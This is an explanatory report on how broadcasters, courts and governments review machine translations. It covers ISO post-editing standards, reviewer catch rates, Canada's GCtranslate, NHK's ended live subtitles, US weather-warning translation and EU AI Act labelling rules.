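*Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), the same organisation's detailed guidance for US state courts, recommends that courts never use the technology in the courtroom and have a professional legal translator review any translated form or document. Staff may use it for brief conversations, such as directing someone to the bathroom, but should switch to a person if the conversation turns to legal rights or procedure. Even directions can go wrong. In one pilot that the organisation's staff watched, the software kept translating "court" as various kinds of sports court, and the clerks couldn't see why visitors were confused.

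Spulak also recommends warning people about possible errors, getting their consent before a machine-translated conversation, and giving them a way to complain. Courts should store the original words and the translation so that someone can investigate. Storing both would have filled the gap in the Kansas record.

California shows why such rules need enforcing. Its app was meant as a last resort for short, simple exchanges, according to a June 2025 presentation that CRLA cites, but clerks used it to discuss restraining orders and pleas. Reviewers checked some of the Spanish conversations and none in other languages, so nobody was checking for errors like the Punjabi one. The state's rules on generative AI already require court staff to verify its output, and the advocates want the same requirement for all machine translation. They also cite a federal purchasing guide from December 2025 and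 a May 2026 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, both of which call for human review.

### Who would contest a news story

A broadcaster usually has the source text, so it starts with better evidence than the Kansas court had. But in news, there is no opposing party whose job is to compare the translation with the original. The harm from a mistranslated story is spread across its readers, and none of them is harmed enough to hire an interpreter.

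Readers complain about text that is obviously bad. Rest of World reports that in April 2023 the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto criticising the Taliban's ban on women working, then deleted it after native speakers ridiculed how it was written. It is unclear whether a machine wrote the message. A fluent mistranslation would probably have drawn fewer complaints.

A minister's press office may monitor foreign coverage and employ people who read both languages and can check translations, but most private individuals in the news have no such help. Complaints will therefore tend to reveal errors about powerful people first. To find the other errors, a broadcaster has to assign a bilingual reviewer to look for mistakes, as a defence lawyer's interpreter does in court.

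## Human review of translated stories

A broadcaster that promises "human oversight" of its translations may mean that an editor skims the finished text, or that two people compare every sentence with the original. There are four common arrangements:

- Target-only review: an editor reads only the translation.
- Bilingual review: someone who reads both languages compares the translation with the source text and corrects errors of meaning, but leaves sentences that are merely clumsy.
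- Full post-editing: a bilingual editor also rewrites the clumsy sentences, until the text reads as if a person had translated it.
- Revision by a second person: another bilingual reader compares the corrected translation with the source text.

If a translation drops a "not" and reports that a court authorised an extradition it refused, a reviewer who reads only the translation will probably approve it. A bilingual reviewer or a post-editor has a good chance of correcting the error, and a reviser has another chance if the first person misses it.

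### What the standards require

Translation companies follow two voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which clients often write into contracts. ISO 18587, from 2017, covers full post-editing. The post-editor must produce a text that readers can understand, matches the content of the source and follows the client's instructions. Post-editors need qualifications similar to a translator's, such as a degree in translation or five years of full-time experience. An annex describes light post-editing, which aims only for a text that readers can understand.

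ISO 17100, from 2015, covers translation by people and excludes post-edited machine translation. It requires "revision" of every translation, in which a second person compares the translation with the source text. A "review", in which someone reads only the target text, is optional. A broadcaster that orders a "review" from a supplier may therefore get a much weaker check than it expects.

ISO 18587 does not require a second person, so a company can meet it with a single post-editor. Both standards regulate qualifications and procedures, but neither limits how many errors may remain.

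### How many errors reviewers catch

Even people who compare a translation with its original miss many errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked two groups to correct French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group had 16 researchers in that field, whom the organisers encouraged to work on their own papers. The other had four people with a background in translation or linguistics, including students. The texts that both groups edited contained about 355 machine translation errors. The researchers properly corrected about 72% of them and the translation group about 54%.

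Four people are too few to show that translators make worse post-editors. The count also includes errors of style, and an editor may be more careful with errors of meaning. But the researchers had an advantage, because many of them had written the original and knew what the French was supposed to mean. A reporter who reads the target language would have the same advantage with their own story.

Annotators in the attention test by Kocmi and colleagues spotted about 70% of random words, and lost negations are harder to see. Assuming that one bilingual reviewer would catch 70% of lost negations is therefore fairly generous.

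A reviewer who reads only the translation can catch only errors that leave a clue in it, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) compared how bilingual and non-bilingual people rely on imperfect translations. The non-bilingual participants relied on them too much because they had no way to evaluate them and did not know what else to do, not because they were confident that the translations were right. An editor who can't read Finnish but has to review a story translated from it on deadline is in much the same position.

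Better translation systems can make errors harder for editors to catch. When translations were clumsy, an awkward sentence often prompted an editor to check the original, and some of those checks uncovered factual errors. A fluent system removes many of those prompts.

Software that highlights possible errors could replace some of the lost prompts. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 professional translators who corrected English texts translated into Italian and Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights from one of two programs or from earlier human corrections. No kind of highlight made everyone faster. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators worked up to twice as slowly on medical texts, but the same share worked up to three times faster on social media posts. A newsroom should test highlights on its own stories before relying on them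 to save time.

### Trust and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it in pathology, where experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from software. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the software. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

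The 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments. The software was right in many of those assessments, so the experts gave in more than 7% of the time when it was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% figure, but it made the resulting mistakes larger.

Pathology is only an analogy for translation, and it may understate the problem because the experts formed their own opinion before they saw the software's, whereas a post-editor usually starts from the machine's version. An editor can copy the experts' procedure by first reading the source text and noting who did what, how many people were involved and who made each claim, then checking the translation for those facts. This takes a minute or two and also helps catch omissions, which are easy to miss when reading the translation first.

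### When two newsrooms check

In the European exchange, the newsroom that wrote a story and the one that wants to publish it may both check the translation. Two checks seem much safer than one. If each newsroom catches 70% of critical errors independently, the first misses 30% and the second misses 30% of those:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Only 9% of the errors would reach readers. But this assumes that every error is equally hard to find. Imagine 100 critical errors, of which 50 leave a clue in the translation and 50 don't. A bilingual reviewer catches 90% of the errors with a clue and 50% of those without, which still averages 70%. After two such reviewers, the number of errors left is:

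50 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 13

The second reviewer catches fewer errors than expected because the first has already removed most of the easy ones. A second reviewer who doesn't know the source language catches far fewer still. For example, suppose the first reviewer leaves 30 errors, and only 5 of them have a clue in the translation. If the second reviewer catches 40% of those 5 and none of the other 25, they find 2 errors.

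| Newsroom that wrote the story | Newsroom that publishes it | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---:|
| Reads both languages | Reads both languages | 13 |
| Reads both languages | Reads only the target language | 28 |
| Reads both languages | Doesn't check | 30 |
| Reads only the source language | Reads only the target language | 80 |

The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. A second reader who can't read the source language adds almost nothing to a good bilingual check. In the last row, most of the errors remain because nobody compared the translation with the original.

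The arrangement can also weaken each check. A journalist in Helsinki who knows that an editor in Lisbon will reread the story may read it less carefully, and the editor may assume that the journalist has checked the facts. The exchange could prevent this by recording whether each reviewer read the source, the translation or both. If no reviewer had read both, the story would need another check, such as sending a back-translation to the original reporter.

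### GCtranslate, where the user is the reviewer

Canada's federal government, which works in English and French, has given its civil servants a translation tool, GCtranslate, whose output they largely check themselves. The government's in-house Translation Bureau developed the tool and trained it on the Bureau's own translations. According to *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025), the Bureau hurried because civil servants were putting potentially sensitive material into free online services.

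GCtranslate launched in one department in June 2025. The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* reports that 69 federal organisations could use it by 30 June 2026 and that it had translated about 380 million words. Professionals translated about 253 million words in the year to 31 March 2026. The periods don't quite match, but the tool clearly translated more words than the professionals did.

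The person who asks for a translation is often the person who wrote the original. In *Discover GCtranslate*, a message to Parks Canada staff, El-Komos tells them to review the output carefully and reminds them that they remain responsible for complying with the country's language law. Reviewing a translation of your own text can work very well if you write well in both languages, as it did for the researchers who corrected their own abstracts. But an English speaker with little French can't even do a target-only review of a French translation, and nobody else has to look at it, unlike in the European exchange.

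The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* (May 2026) makes the tool the default for routine internal translation, but requires a professional translator to review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. The rule seems to have reached staff in a weaker form. El-Komos's message "strongly" recommends consulting the Bureau about highly visible text, or text in which errors could affect safety, but doesn't require it. The message adds that revision typically takes one business day, which would suit an annual report but would be too slow for most news.

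Professional review of everything would require many more people. If a post-editor corrects 1,000 words an hour for 1,500 hours a year, 380 million words would take about 250 full-time post-editors. The Bureau had 683 translators in March 2026, including managers and inactive staff. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that the Bureau plans to lose 339 employees of all kinds over five years by not replacing people who leave. The union says over 90% of federal translation is into French, so French speakers suffer most when quality declines. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, wants a qualified professional involved to avoid errors.

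In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported a large number of translation errors in GCtranslate's first six months. A large number is to be expected, because the tool handled an average of a million words a day early on, according to the Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a slide presentation for civil servants. At that volume, one error per 10,000 words would have produced about 100 errors a day. To judge the tool or the people checking its translations, one would need to know how many errors changed the meaning and how many remained when someone sent or published the text.

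The presentation includes an example in which "Bin", presumably someone's name, becomes *poubelle*, the French word for a rubbish bin. A French speaker would easily catch that mistake, but an English speaker who doesn't know French might send it.

### Deciding which stories get which review

The Bureau asks civil servants to consider whether a translation error could damage the government's reputation, lead to complaints or legal proceedings, endanger health or safety, or violate the language law. It lists informal emails, personal notes and minutes of internal meetings among the texts suitable for AI translation. It warns that errors could have serious consequences in anything for public release, even social media posts.

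Under that rule, a professional would have to check every news story. A broadcaster that wants to check some stories less thoroughly can make a finer distinction by asking about harm, language quality and urgency, in that order.

An editor should judge possible harm from the source text, because the translation may have dropped a word such as "allegedly" that signals the risk. A story belongs in the high-harm group if it accuses an identifiable person, if it reports deaths, a court ruling or an election result, or if it contains advice that people may act on, such as an evacuation order. Stories with a fixed format and little at stake, such as concert listings, are routine, and all others are ordinary.

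The launch test measures translation quality for each language. If a language's translations had more critical errors than the broadcaster allows, or if the supplier has since changed the model and nobody has retested it, every story in that language needs a stronger check.

| Possible harm | Language within the limit | Language over the limit or untested |
|---|---|---|
| High | Full post-editing and revision by a second person | The same, or don't publish |
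| Ordinary | Bilingual review | Full post-editing |
| Routine | Target-only review after automatic checks, with a regular bilingual sample | Bilingual review |

When a story is urgent, the newsroom should translate less of it but check the translation as carefully as usual. A bilingual reader who needs about one second per word can compare a 60-word earthquake alert with its source in a minute. The newsroom can then publish the alert and add the rest of the 600-word story once someone has checked it. If the only bilingual editor is asleep, it is more reasonable to phone them about 60 words than about 600.

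Editors will sometimes put a story in the wrong group, for example when a football report mentions a player's arrest in the ninth paragraph. The rule should let any reviewer move a story up a group but require a second person's agreement to move one down.

### Forty stories and a team of four

A service that translates 40 stories a day, each 600 words long, has 24,000 words to check. Post-editing speed varies a great deal. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, the fastest translators into Dutch processed more than 300 characters of source text a minute. At about six characters per English word, including the space, that is about 50 words a minute, or 12 minutes per story.

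Planning around the fastest people in an experiment would be unwise. At a third of their speed, or 1,000 words an hour, an editor needs 36 minutes per story, so full post-editing of all 40 stories takes 24 editor-hours a day. Four editors with six hours each for translation could cover that only on days when all four work. The service publishes seven days a week and each editor works five, so they have 120 hours a week for 168 hours of work.

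Applying the rule in a language that passed its launch test reduces the load. Say that 10 of the stories are high-harm, 20 ordinary and 10 routine:

| Stories | Review | Minutes per story | Hours a day |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Full post-editing, then revision by a colleague | 36 + 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 | Bilingual review, including corrections | 15 | 5.0 |
| 10 | Target-only review of the text and any automatic alarms | 5 | 0.8 |

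The total is 13.5 hours a day, or about 95 a week, which leaves 25 hours to spare. When one person is on holiday, the team has only 90 hours and has to drop a few stories. It also needs at least two people on duty whenever it publishes a high-harm story, so it can't leave one editor alone every Sunday.

The team could use the spare hours for a second bilingual check of the ordinary stories. If 2% of those stories have a critical error before review, there is one such error every two and a half days. One reviewer who catches 70% of these errors would let one through about every eight days. Adding a second bilingual reviewer would reduce this to about one every 19 days, assuming the same mixture of easy and hard errors as before. The extra check would take 23 hours a week, which is almost all the spare time, so the team could do it only when nobody was away.

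All of this depends on the assumed speeds. A broadcaster can measure its own by timing its editors on a few dozen stories, much as the BBC's evaluators timed their corrections in the 2023 test that Slator describes. It should do this on a busy day, because a rota based on a quiet day will leave editors rushing when there is a lot of news.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors are just as useful for checking reviewers in daily work as during a launch test. Sarti and colleagues tested how thorough their translators were by planting 13 critical errors in texts of 413 segments. For example, they negated statements, reversed adjectives, changed the order of numbers and corrupted acronyms. They used the same errors in Italian and Dutch to compare the two.

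A newsroom with four editors could measure how many translation errors they catch by having someone who isn't reviewing that day plant two errors a week for each editor. If the editors caught 28 of the 40 errors planted over five weeks, their catch rate would be 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Ten errors per person are too few to rank individuals, so the rate describes only the team.

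The best errors to plant in a test are ones that the system has made and an editor has caught, recreated in similar stories. Invented errors tend to be too easy to spot. The publishing software also has to block any story with a planted error until someone has removed the error, because falsely reporting that someone was convicted would be worse than not testing at all.

The same method can show whether two reviewers miss errors independently. The newsroom gives both reviewers the same 40 errors without letting either see the other's corrections. If each misses 12 and their misses are independent, they should both miss only about 3 or 4 of the same errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 40 = 3.6). If they both miss the same 8, they share a weakness, and a third reviewer with the same training may not help much. The newsroom should look at what those 8 have in common. If they are all omissions, for instance,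 a checklist of facts from the source might help more than another reader.

A newsroom could also compare types of review by hiding the source text from some reviewers. It could then measure, rather than assume, what share of errors reviewers catch when they read only the translation. The result might persuade an editor who thinks that reading the translation is enough to reconsider.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more careful. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, experiencing the effects of errors led participants to reconsider how much they would rely on machine translation. Editors can go for weeks without seeing a critical error, and an occasional planted one reminds them why they are checking. But they need to know about the tests in advance and see the results, or they may reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trap them.

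### When the alternative is no news

The best argument for lighter review is that many readers would otherwise get nothing in their language. If a broadcaster can't afford two bilingual readers for every story, a rule requiring them mainly protects the broadcaster. Readers may then run the English story through their browser's translator, and nobody will have checked that version.

Canada's experience gives this argument some support. About 30% of GCtranslate's translations are from French to English, compared with about 7% of the professionals' work for departments. Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants* also reports a "noticeable increase" in French-to-English translation since the tool arrived. One likely reason is that some French speakers now write in French where they would once have written in English for their colleagues'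 sake. They might not do so if they had to wait a day for a translator to handle each email.

But someone who finds a strange sentence in a colleague's email can ask the colleague what it means. News readers can't easily do that, and they have good reason to trust a story on a broadcaster's own site more than a browser tool's output. And if a translation wrongly says a man was convicted, he would have been better off without it.

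A broadcaster can usually publish fewer stories rather than reduce checking. The team of four has about 17 hours a day on average, enough for 22 stories with full post-editing and revision. It can therefore publish 40 stories with mixed review or 22 with the strongest review, and readers get news either way. Lighter review is worthwhile for concert listings, where an error does little harm and the time saved can go to a court report. It is much harder to justify for the court report, since the newsroom could drop a few listings to make time to check it properly.

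## Translation published without an editor

Some machine-translated news reaches the public without even a light review. Live subtitles appear within seconds of the speech, and a tornado warning is useless if it comes too late, so there is no time for an editor to check either. Social media platforms also translate a broadcaster's posts without asking the broadcaster.

### NHK and the Senkaku Islands

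From April 2020, Japan's public broadcaster NHK offered translated subtitles on the live stream of its 24-hour English television channel. NHK created English subtitles from the audio, and Google's translation service converted them into the other languages in real time (Jiji Press, *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service*, 2025). The service began with six languages and had nine by 2022, when NHK added Ukrainian.

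At 4 pm on 10 February 2025, the channel reported on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. An NHK employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, by their Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands. NHK stopped the subtitles in every language that day and announced on 12 February that the service was over. According to Yahoo News Japan's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), staff reviewing the previous week had already found similar cases in the preceding four days.

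Chinese speakers normally call the islands Diaoyu, and a system trained on Chinese text will tend to do the same, so the name was not a mistranslation in the usual sense. The subtitles even preserved Japan's position by placing the "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and describing them as under Japanese control. Spanish presents a similar problem because its normal name for the Falkland Islands is *Islas Malvinas*, the name Argentina uses.

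A bilingual annotator would probably find no error in such a subtitle, and software that compared it with an ordinary human translation could give it full marks. NHK objected on editorial grounds, because a Japanese public broadcaster had used the name associated with China's claim. An accuracy test can catch this only if the broadcaster has first given the human or software scorers a list of the names to use in each language.

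NHK had a recent reason to be sensitive about the islands. Asia Business Daily's *"Senkaku is Chinese territory"... NHK Chinese staff made patriotic remarks on air* reports that in August 2024, a human announcer on NHK's Chinese-language radio news departed from the script and spent about 20 seconds saying the islands belonged to China. NHK apologised for the breach, which was much more serious than the subtitles.

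NHK ended subtitles in nine languages after a problem with a name in one of them. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, gave a broader reason, "the issue of unstable translations", according to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). If the name had been the only problem, NHK could have corrected the Chinese subtitles and kept the other languages, such as Ukrainian.

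Inaba also called for NHK to develop its own translation system urgently. NHK's research laboratories have since run a competition for systems that translate whole news articles from Japanese into English, described in Shirai, Kinugawa and colleagues' *Findings of the WAT 2025 Shared Task on Japanese–English Article-level News Translation* (2025). The software company Medianavi announced in *ローカルAIで、取材素材の文字起こしから編集の下準備まで* (2026) that NHK Technologies, a company related to NHK, is helping to develop a tool that transcribes and translates recorded footage on a newsroom's own computers. Both projects deal with material that an editor has time to check, unlike the live subtitles, which do not appear to have returned.

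### How errors build up in live subtitles

Live subtitling usually starts with speech recognition, which chooses words much as a translation system does, but from sound instead of a source text. When applause drowns out a speaker or a name is new to the software, the sound helps less, and the software may substitute a more familiar name or produce fluent words that nobody spoke.

LiveSub's *Japanese news livestreams with live English subtitles (free)* (2026), a guide from the maker of a subtitling tool, calls news one of the easier cases because announcers speak clearly and one at a time. News viewers most need the names of people, places and organisations to be right, but the guide lists these as a hard part because they change with every story.

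Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Like many translation scores, this counts a lost "not" the same as an "a" written instead of "the".

The translation software also often receives part of a sentence. LiveSub's subtitles appear one to two seconds behind the speaker, which is two and a half to five words at 150 words a minute. Suppose a newsreader says "Prosecutors have dropped their claim that the minister took a bribe", and the software splits the sentence after "that". The second subtitle, translated alone, will read "The minister took a bribe". The translation is faithful, but a viewer who sees only that subtitle reads a false accusation. Some systems revise a subtitle as more words arrive, but viewers who have already read it and looked away will miss the correction.

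Subtitles also have limited space. WMT's *Video Subtitle Translation* (2026), the rules for a test of prepared subtitles, requires translations to fit on the screen and match the original timing. This encourages systems to shorten sentences, and a single word such as "allegedly" is easy to lose. Systems in that test can use plot summaries, character lists and glossaries. Newsrooms often have the newsreader's script in advance, which is even more useful. Translating it before the broadcast would avoid recognition errors and half-sentences, leaving only interviews and other unscripted speech for the live system.

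Small error rates at each stage add up. As an illustration, suppose that speech recognition introduces a serious error into 2% of subtitles, bad splitting into 1% and translation into 1%. If the errors are independent, the share of subtitles with at least one is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 4%

At ten subtitles a minute, viewers would see about 24 seriously wrong ones an hour. In a service like NHK's, a mistake in the English subtitles would also spread to every other language, while an error in translating them might affect only one.

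Few error rates have been measured for live translated news, and the 2025 conference evaluation used recorded speech. The technology is also changing quickly. *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* (Stasimioti, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe, which was trained on more than 70 languages for uses including live captions. A broadcaster would learn more from a launch test on a few hours of old bulletins. Reviewers would also count the subtitles that become false only when the software splits a sentence.

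### Weather warnings

The case for publishing without an editor is much stronger when people have only minutes to reach shelter. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, where many people spoke only Spanish. The local Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the warning. But Yoksoulian explains in *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (2026) that the literal translation failed because the English word "warning" has no Spanish equivalent.

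The US National Weather Service began its automatic translation project in 2021 and later chose the company LILT to build the system. In *From Binary to Bilingual*, Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025) describe training it on hurricane-season texts that forecasters in Puerto Rico had translated into Spanish. They also looked for words that Spanish speakers from different countries would understand. The forecasters had always used *tronada* for "thunderstorm", but Cuban and Mexican colleagues didn't recognise it, so the system now uses *tormenta eléctrica*.

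Before the project, a Puerto Rican forecaster needed 45 minutes to an hour to translate a tropical cyclone advisory. By 2023, correcting the system's draft took five to seven minutes. The Service translates urgent warnings without a forecaster. The system reuses approved translations of any sentences already in its memory, translates the rest and publishes the result. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this takes about a minute.

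The Service's best-known accuracy figures, 95% to 99%, measure how closely the system's suggested words matched the forecasters' final text. LILT doesn't calculate them for translations that nobody edits, so they don't apply to these warnings. To check unedited translations, the Service has a second system without the weather training translate them back, and software scores the result against the original.

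One of the team's examples shows how misleading such a score can be. The system translated the title "Tropical Weather Outlook" into Spanish exactly as a human translator had. Translated back into English, it became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics", which scored 6.6 out of 100 on BLEU. The team counts any score below 15 as bad. BLEU is known to work poorly on short phrases, but the Spanish also scored only 0.72 on COMET, which is meant to compare meaning, while a French version that replaced "outlook" with "forecast" scored 0.94.

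The scores go to a dashboard that shows staff which languages and types of text need more training. This can improve future warnings but doesn't stop a bad one from going out. The public can also rate a translation with a thumbs up or down, and a low rating sends it to a human reviewer, though the storm may be over by then.

The website shows the English beside the translation, with a notice that the text may contain omissions and errors and that the English "is always the authorized version". This protects the Service more than it helps a Vietnamese speaker who can't read English. But an imperfectly translated warning will often be better than none, especially because most warnings repeat the same few sentences with different places and times. The worst errors would be a wrong place, a wrong time or a reversed instruction, and average scores and thumbs-up counts don't measure how often these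 occur.

### When the translations stopped

The contract with LILT expired in March 2025, and the Service suspended automatic translation at the beginning of April. A new government policy delayed the renewal by requiring department-level review of all contracts over $100,000 at the Service's parent agency, according to MeriTalk. Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025) reports the agency's announcement that translations would be back by 28 April. While translation was suspended, flash floods hit parts of Louisiana, the environmental news site Grist reported.

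Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) puts the new contract at $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million, and reports that the Service now has limited ability to improve its models. An internal memo that Grist saw showed that radio stations in the Service's southern region, home to 77 million people, would not go back to their earlier method of translating broadcasts into Spanish. An agency that replaces an older method with software needs to keep a way of working without the software.

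In December 2025, about a quarter of the National Weather Service's local offices offered automatic translations, in Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The project team's poster, *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (2026), puts the total at up to 12 languages. The others may have been added after April 2026, when the new contract first allowed work on them. The National Hurricane Center has officially issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season, but the Service still labels its main translation website experimental. *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the federal government's audit office, found that the project had no measurable performance goals and recommended that the Service set some.

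The Service sends Spanish emergency alerts to mobile phones from templates, because the phone system can't handle all the characters an automatic translation might contain. A translator can also check the fixed sentences in advance, as with hospital templates.

### Translations added by platforms

Readers can see a false version of a story even when the broadcaster has checked every word it published. In 2026, BBC Cymru Fyw, the BBC's Welsh-language news service, posted a story on Facebook about two farmers. Facebook's English version described "an ethnic harvesting challenge" in memory of "two of the victims". A Bluesky user, cited in *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026), explained that the farmers had sheared sheep for 24 hours to raise money for charity. The original Welsh phrase, *her gneifio eithriadol*, means an exceptional shearing challenge, which supports the user's explanation.

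Few readers would believe a report of ethnic harvesting, but other mistranslations are more plausible. In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada about the death of the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta translated the post into English as an announcement that Siddaramaiah himself had died, and later apologised. The original post was harmless and correct, like the mistranslated Facebook greeting that led to an arrest in 2017.

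Facebook also mistranslated a Spanish post from the National Hurricane Center about Hurricane Beryl in 2024, turning *marejada ciclónica*, the correct term for storm surge, into "cyclonic dizziness". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out that this confused only English speakers, who could have read the Center's English posts instead. People don't have that alternative when they rely on an automatic translation because no official one exists.

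Platform translations can also add errors to a story that a machine has already translated. If the BBC translates an English report into Polish and a platform translates the Polish post back into English, the reader gets a twice-translated version of a report that is available in the original English on the BBC's site. Broadcasters can reduce the risk by linking to an official version in the reader's language, where there is one. They can also check their most sensitive posts in the platform's translator and reword any sentence that it mistranslates. But the platform can change its software afterwards, and the broadcaster can't correct the translation that readers see.

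### Comparing the safeguards

For translations it does control, a broadcaster has several options. NHK's experience is a useful test of them:

| Safeguard | Effect on an error like NHK's | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay | None, unless someone or something checks the names | Subtitles or video arrive later |
| Locked names | Prevents it if the islands are on the list | Someone must update the list in every language |
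| Fewer languages | Makes it likelier that staff notice | Some viewers lose their subtitles |
| Excluded topics | Prevents it if territorial disputes are excluded | Viewers lose some of the most important stories |
| On-screen warning | None | Very little |
| Off switch | Stops it from recurring | Correct subtitles disappear too |

NHK's subtitles already carried notices that the translation was automatic and might not be complete. Such a notice may make viewers more careful, but they can't tell from it which subtitle to doubt, and a broadcaster that uses one must still follow its own policy on names.

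Delaying the subtitles does more to reduce splitting errors. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS did this in June 2026 for Chinese subtitles on a speech by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who often switches between English, Mandarin and Taiwanese. According to the press release *TVBS deploys AI translation for NVIDIA GTC Taipei keynote* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), the delay gave the system more context for each sentence. TVBS had also compiled a list of product names and technical terms beforehand. The release quotes viewers who admired the result, but viewers who needed the subtitles could not judge how faithful they were. A technology speech is also easier to prepare for than breaking news.

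A short delay does not leave time for a full bilingual check. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, and a reviewer who needs one second per word would take two and a half hours to compare them with the translation. A person watching live can check only a few high-risk details, such as disputed names, death tolls and accusations. NHK's ten versions ran all day and produced 240 hours of subtitles, so even this limited check would take 30 eight-hour shifts a day, or six if there were only two languages.

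Locked names are therefore the most cost-effective protection against known problems, while a delay with a human monitor works better for new ones. A broadcaster that can't afford monitors should at least exclude live reports of criminal cases, elections and territorial disputes from unedited translation. The newsroom can usually identify these reports from the running order, but it can't anticipate a guest raising one of these subjects unexpectedly.

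Every shift needs a named person who can switch off the translation without calling a manager. NHK acted on the day its employee noticed the name, but similar cases had occurred on earlier days, which shows that an off switch helps only once someone notices an error. The person in charge of it should be able to switch off one language at a time and should know in advance which errors justify doing so. Showing no subtitles for an hour does little harm during a concert or a press conference, but switching off the translation of a tornado warning could be more dangerous than the error, so that person also needs an approved template to send in its place.

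## Labels, corrections and legal duties

A broadcaster may have to tell readers that software translated a story, and it must correct the story if the translation is wrong. A European Union law now covers disclosure, while corrections fall under older accuracy rules that apply to all news.

### The EU's disclosure rule

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. An organisation that publishes such text must say so if it used AI to generate or manipulate it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "public interest" includes politics, courts, policing, health and any economic or cultural development that people might debate, so nearly all news qualifies.

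The organisation doesn't need to label text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Article 50(4) doesn't mention translation, but it presumably requires a label on AI translations that nobody has reviewed. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include an article that a person wrote and AI helped to translate, provided that someone has reviewed the translation. That example would be pointless if the rule didn't cover translations.

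A broadcaster could argue against this reading by pointing to Article 50(2), which makes AI companies add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. The Commission exempts translations from that rule as a minor alteration, like spellchecking, so the broadcaster could say that a faithful translation isn't "generated or manipulated" text either. But Article 50(4) contains no exemption for minor alterations, and a broadcaster can't know that a translation is faithful if nobody has checked it. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, adding a label is a cheap way to avoid a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

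The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that AI companies have until 2 December 2026 to add marks to the output of existing systems, but publishers got no extra time. A translation published before 2 August needs no label, but one made in July and published in September does, unless someone has reviewed it.

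Broadcasters outside the EU also have to comply if they direct AI output at people inside it. The BBC's Polish, Hungarian and Romanian sites are aimed at readers in EU countries, so the rule almost certainly covers them.

Responsibility is less clear in the European exchange. The European Commission puts the duty to label on whoever decides how to use the AI system, not on a broadcaster that merely passes on someone else's AI-generated text. A Portuguese newsroom that has the exchange's software translate a Finnish story is probably responsible for the label, but it may not be if it republishes a translation that the Finnish newsroom ordered. The members should agree on who adds the label, and the exchange should pass it on with the text.

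### What counts as review

Human review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text, and the European Commission treats checking the facts as the minimum. Editorial control requires a responsible editor who can approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance, and who uses that power. Spellchecking, a cursory approval and simply having an editorial policy don't count. Automated checks don't count either, so a broadcaster can't avoid the label by running quality estimation software.

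The European Commission's guidelines don't require the reviewer to read both languages. An editor who knows no Finnish might well satisfy them by checking the names and dates in a Portuguese translation against other news reports. The Commission doesn't address the objection that such an editor lacks the relevant knowledge. Its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) also lets media companies that already follow editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. A broadcaster could therefore legally publish a translation without a label after a review that had little chance of catching a reversed verdict. The US health-care rule is stricter because it requires reviewers to be proficient in both languages.

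The exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance of a text after an editor has approved it. For example, if software retranslates an approved Polish story because the English original has changed, the broadcaster has to review the new version or label it.

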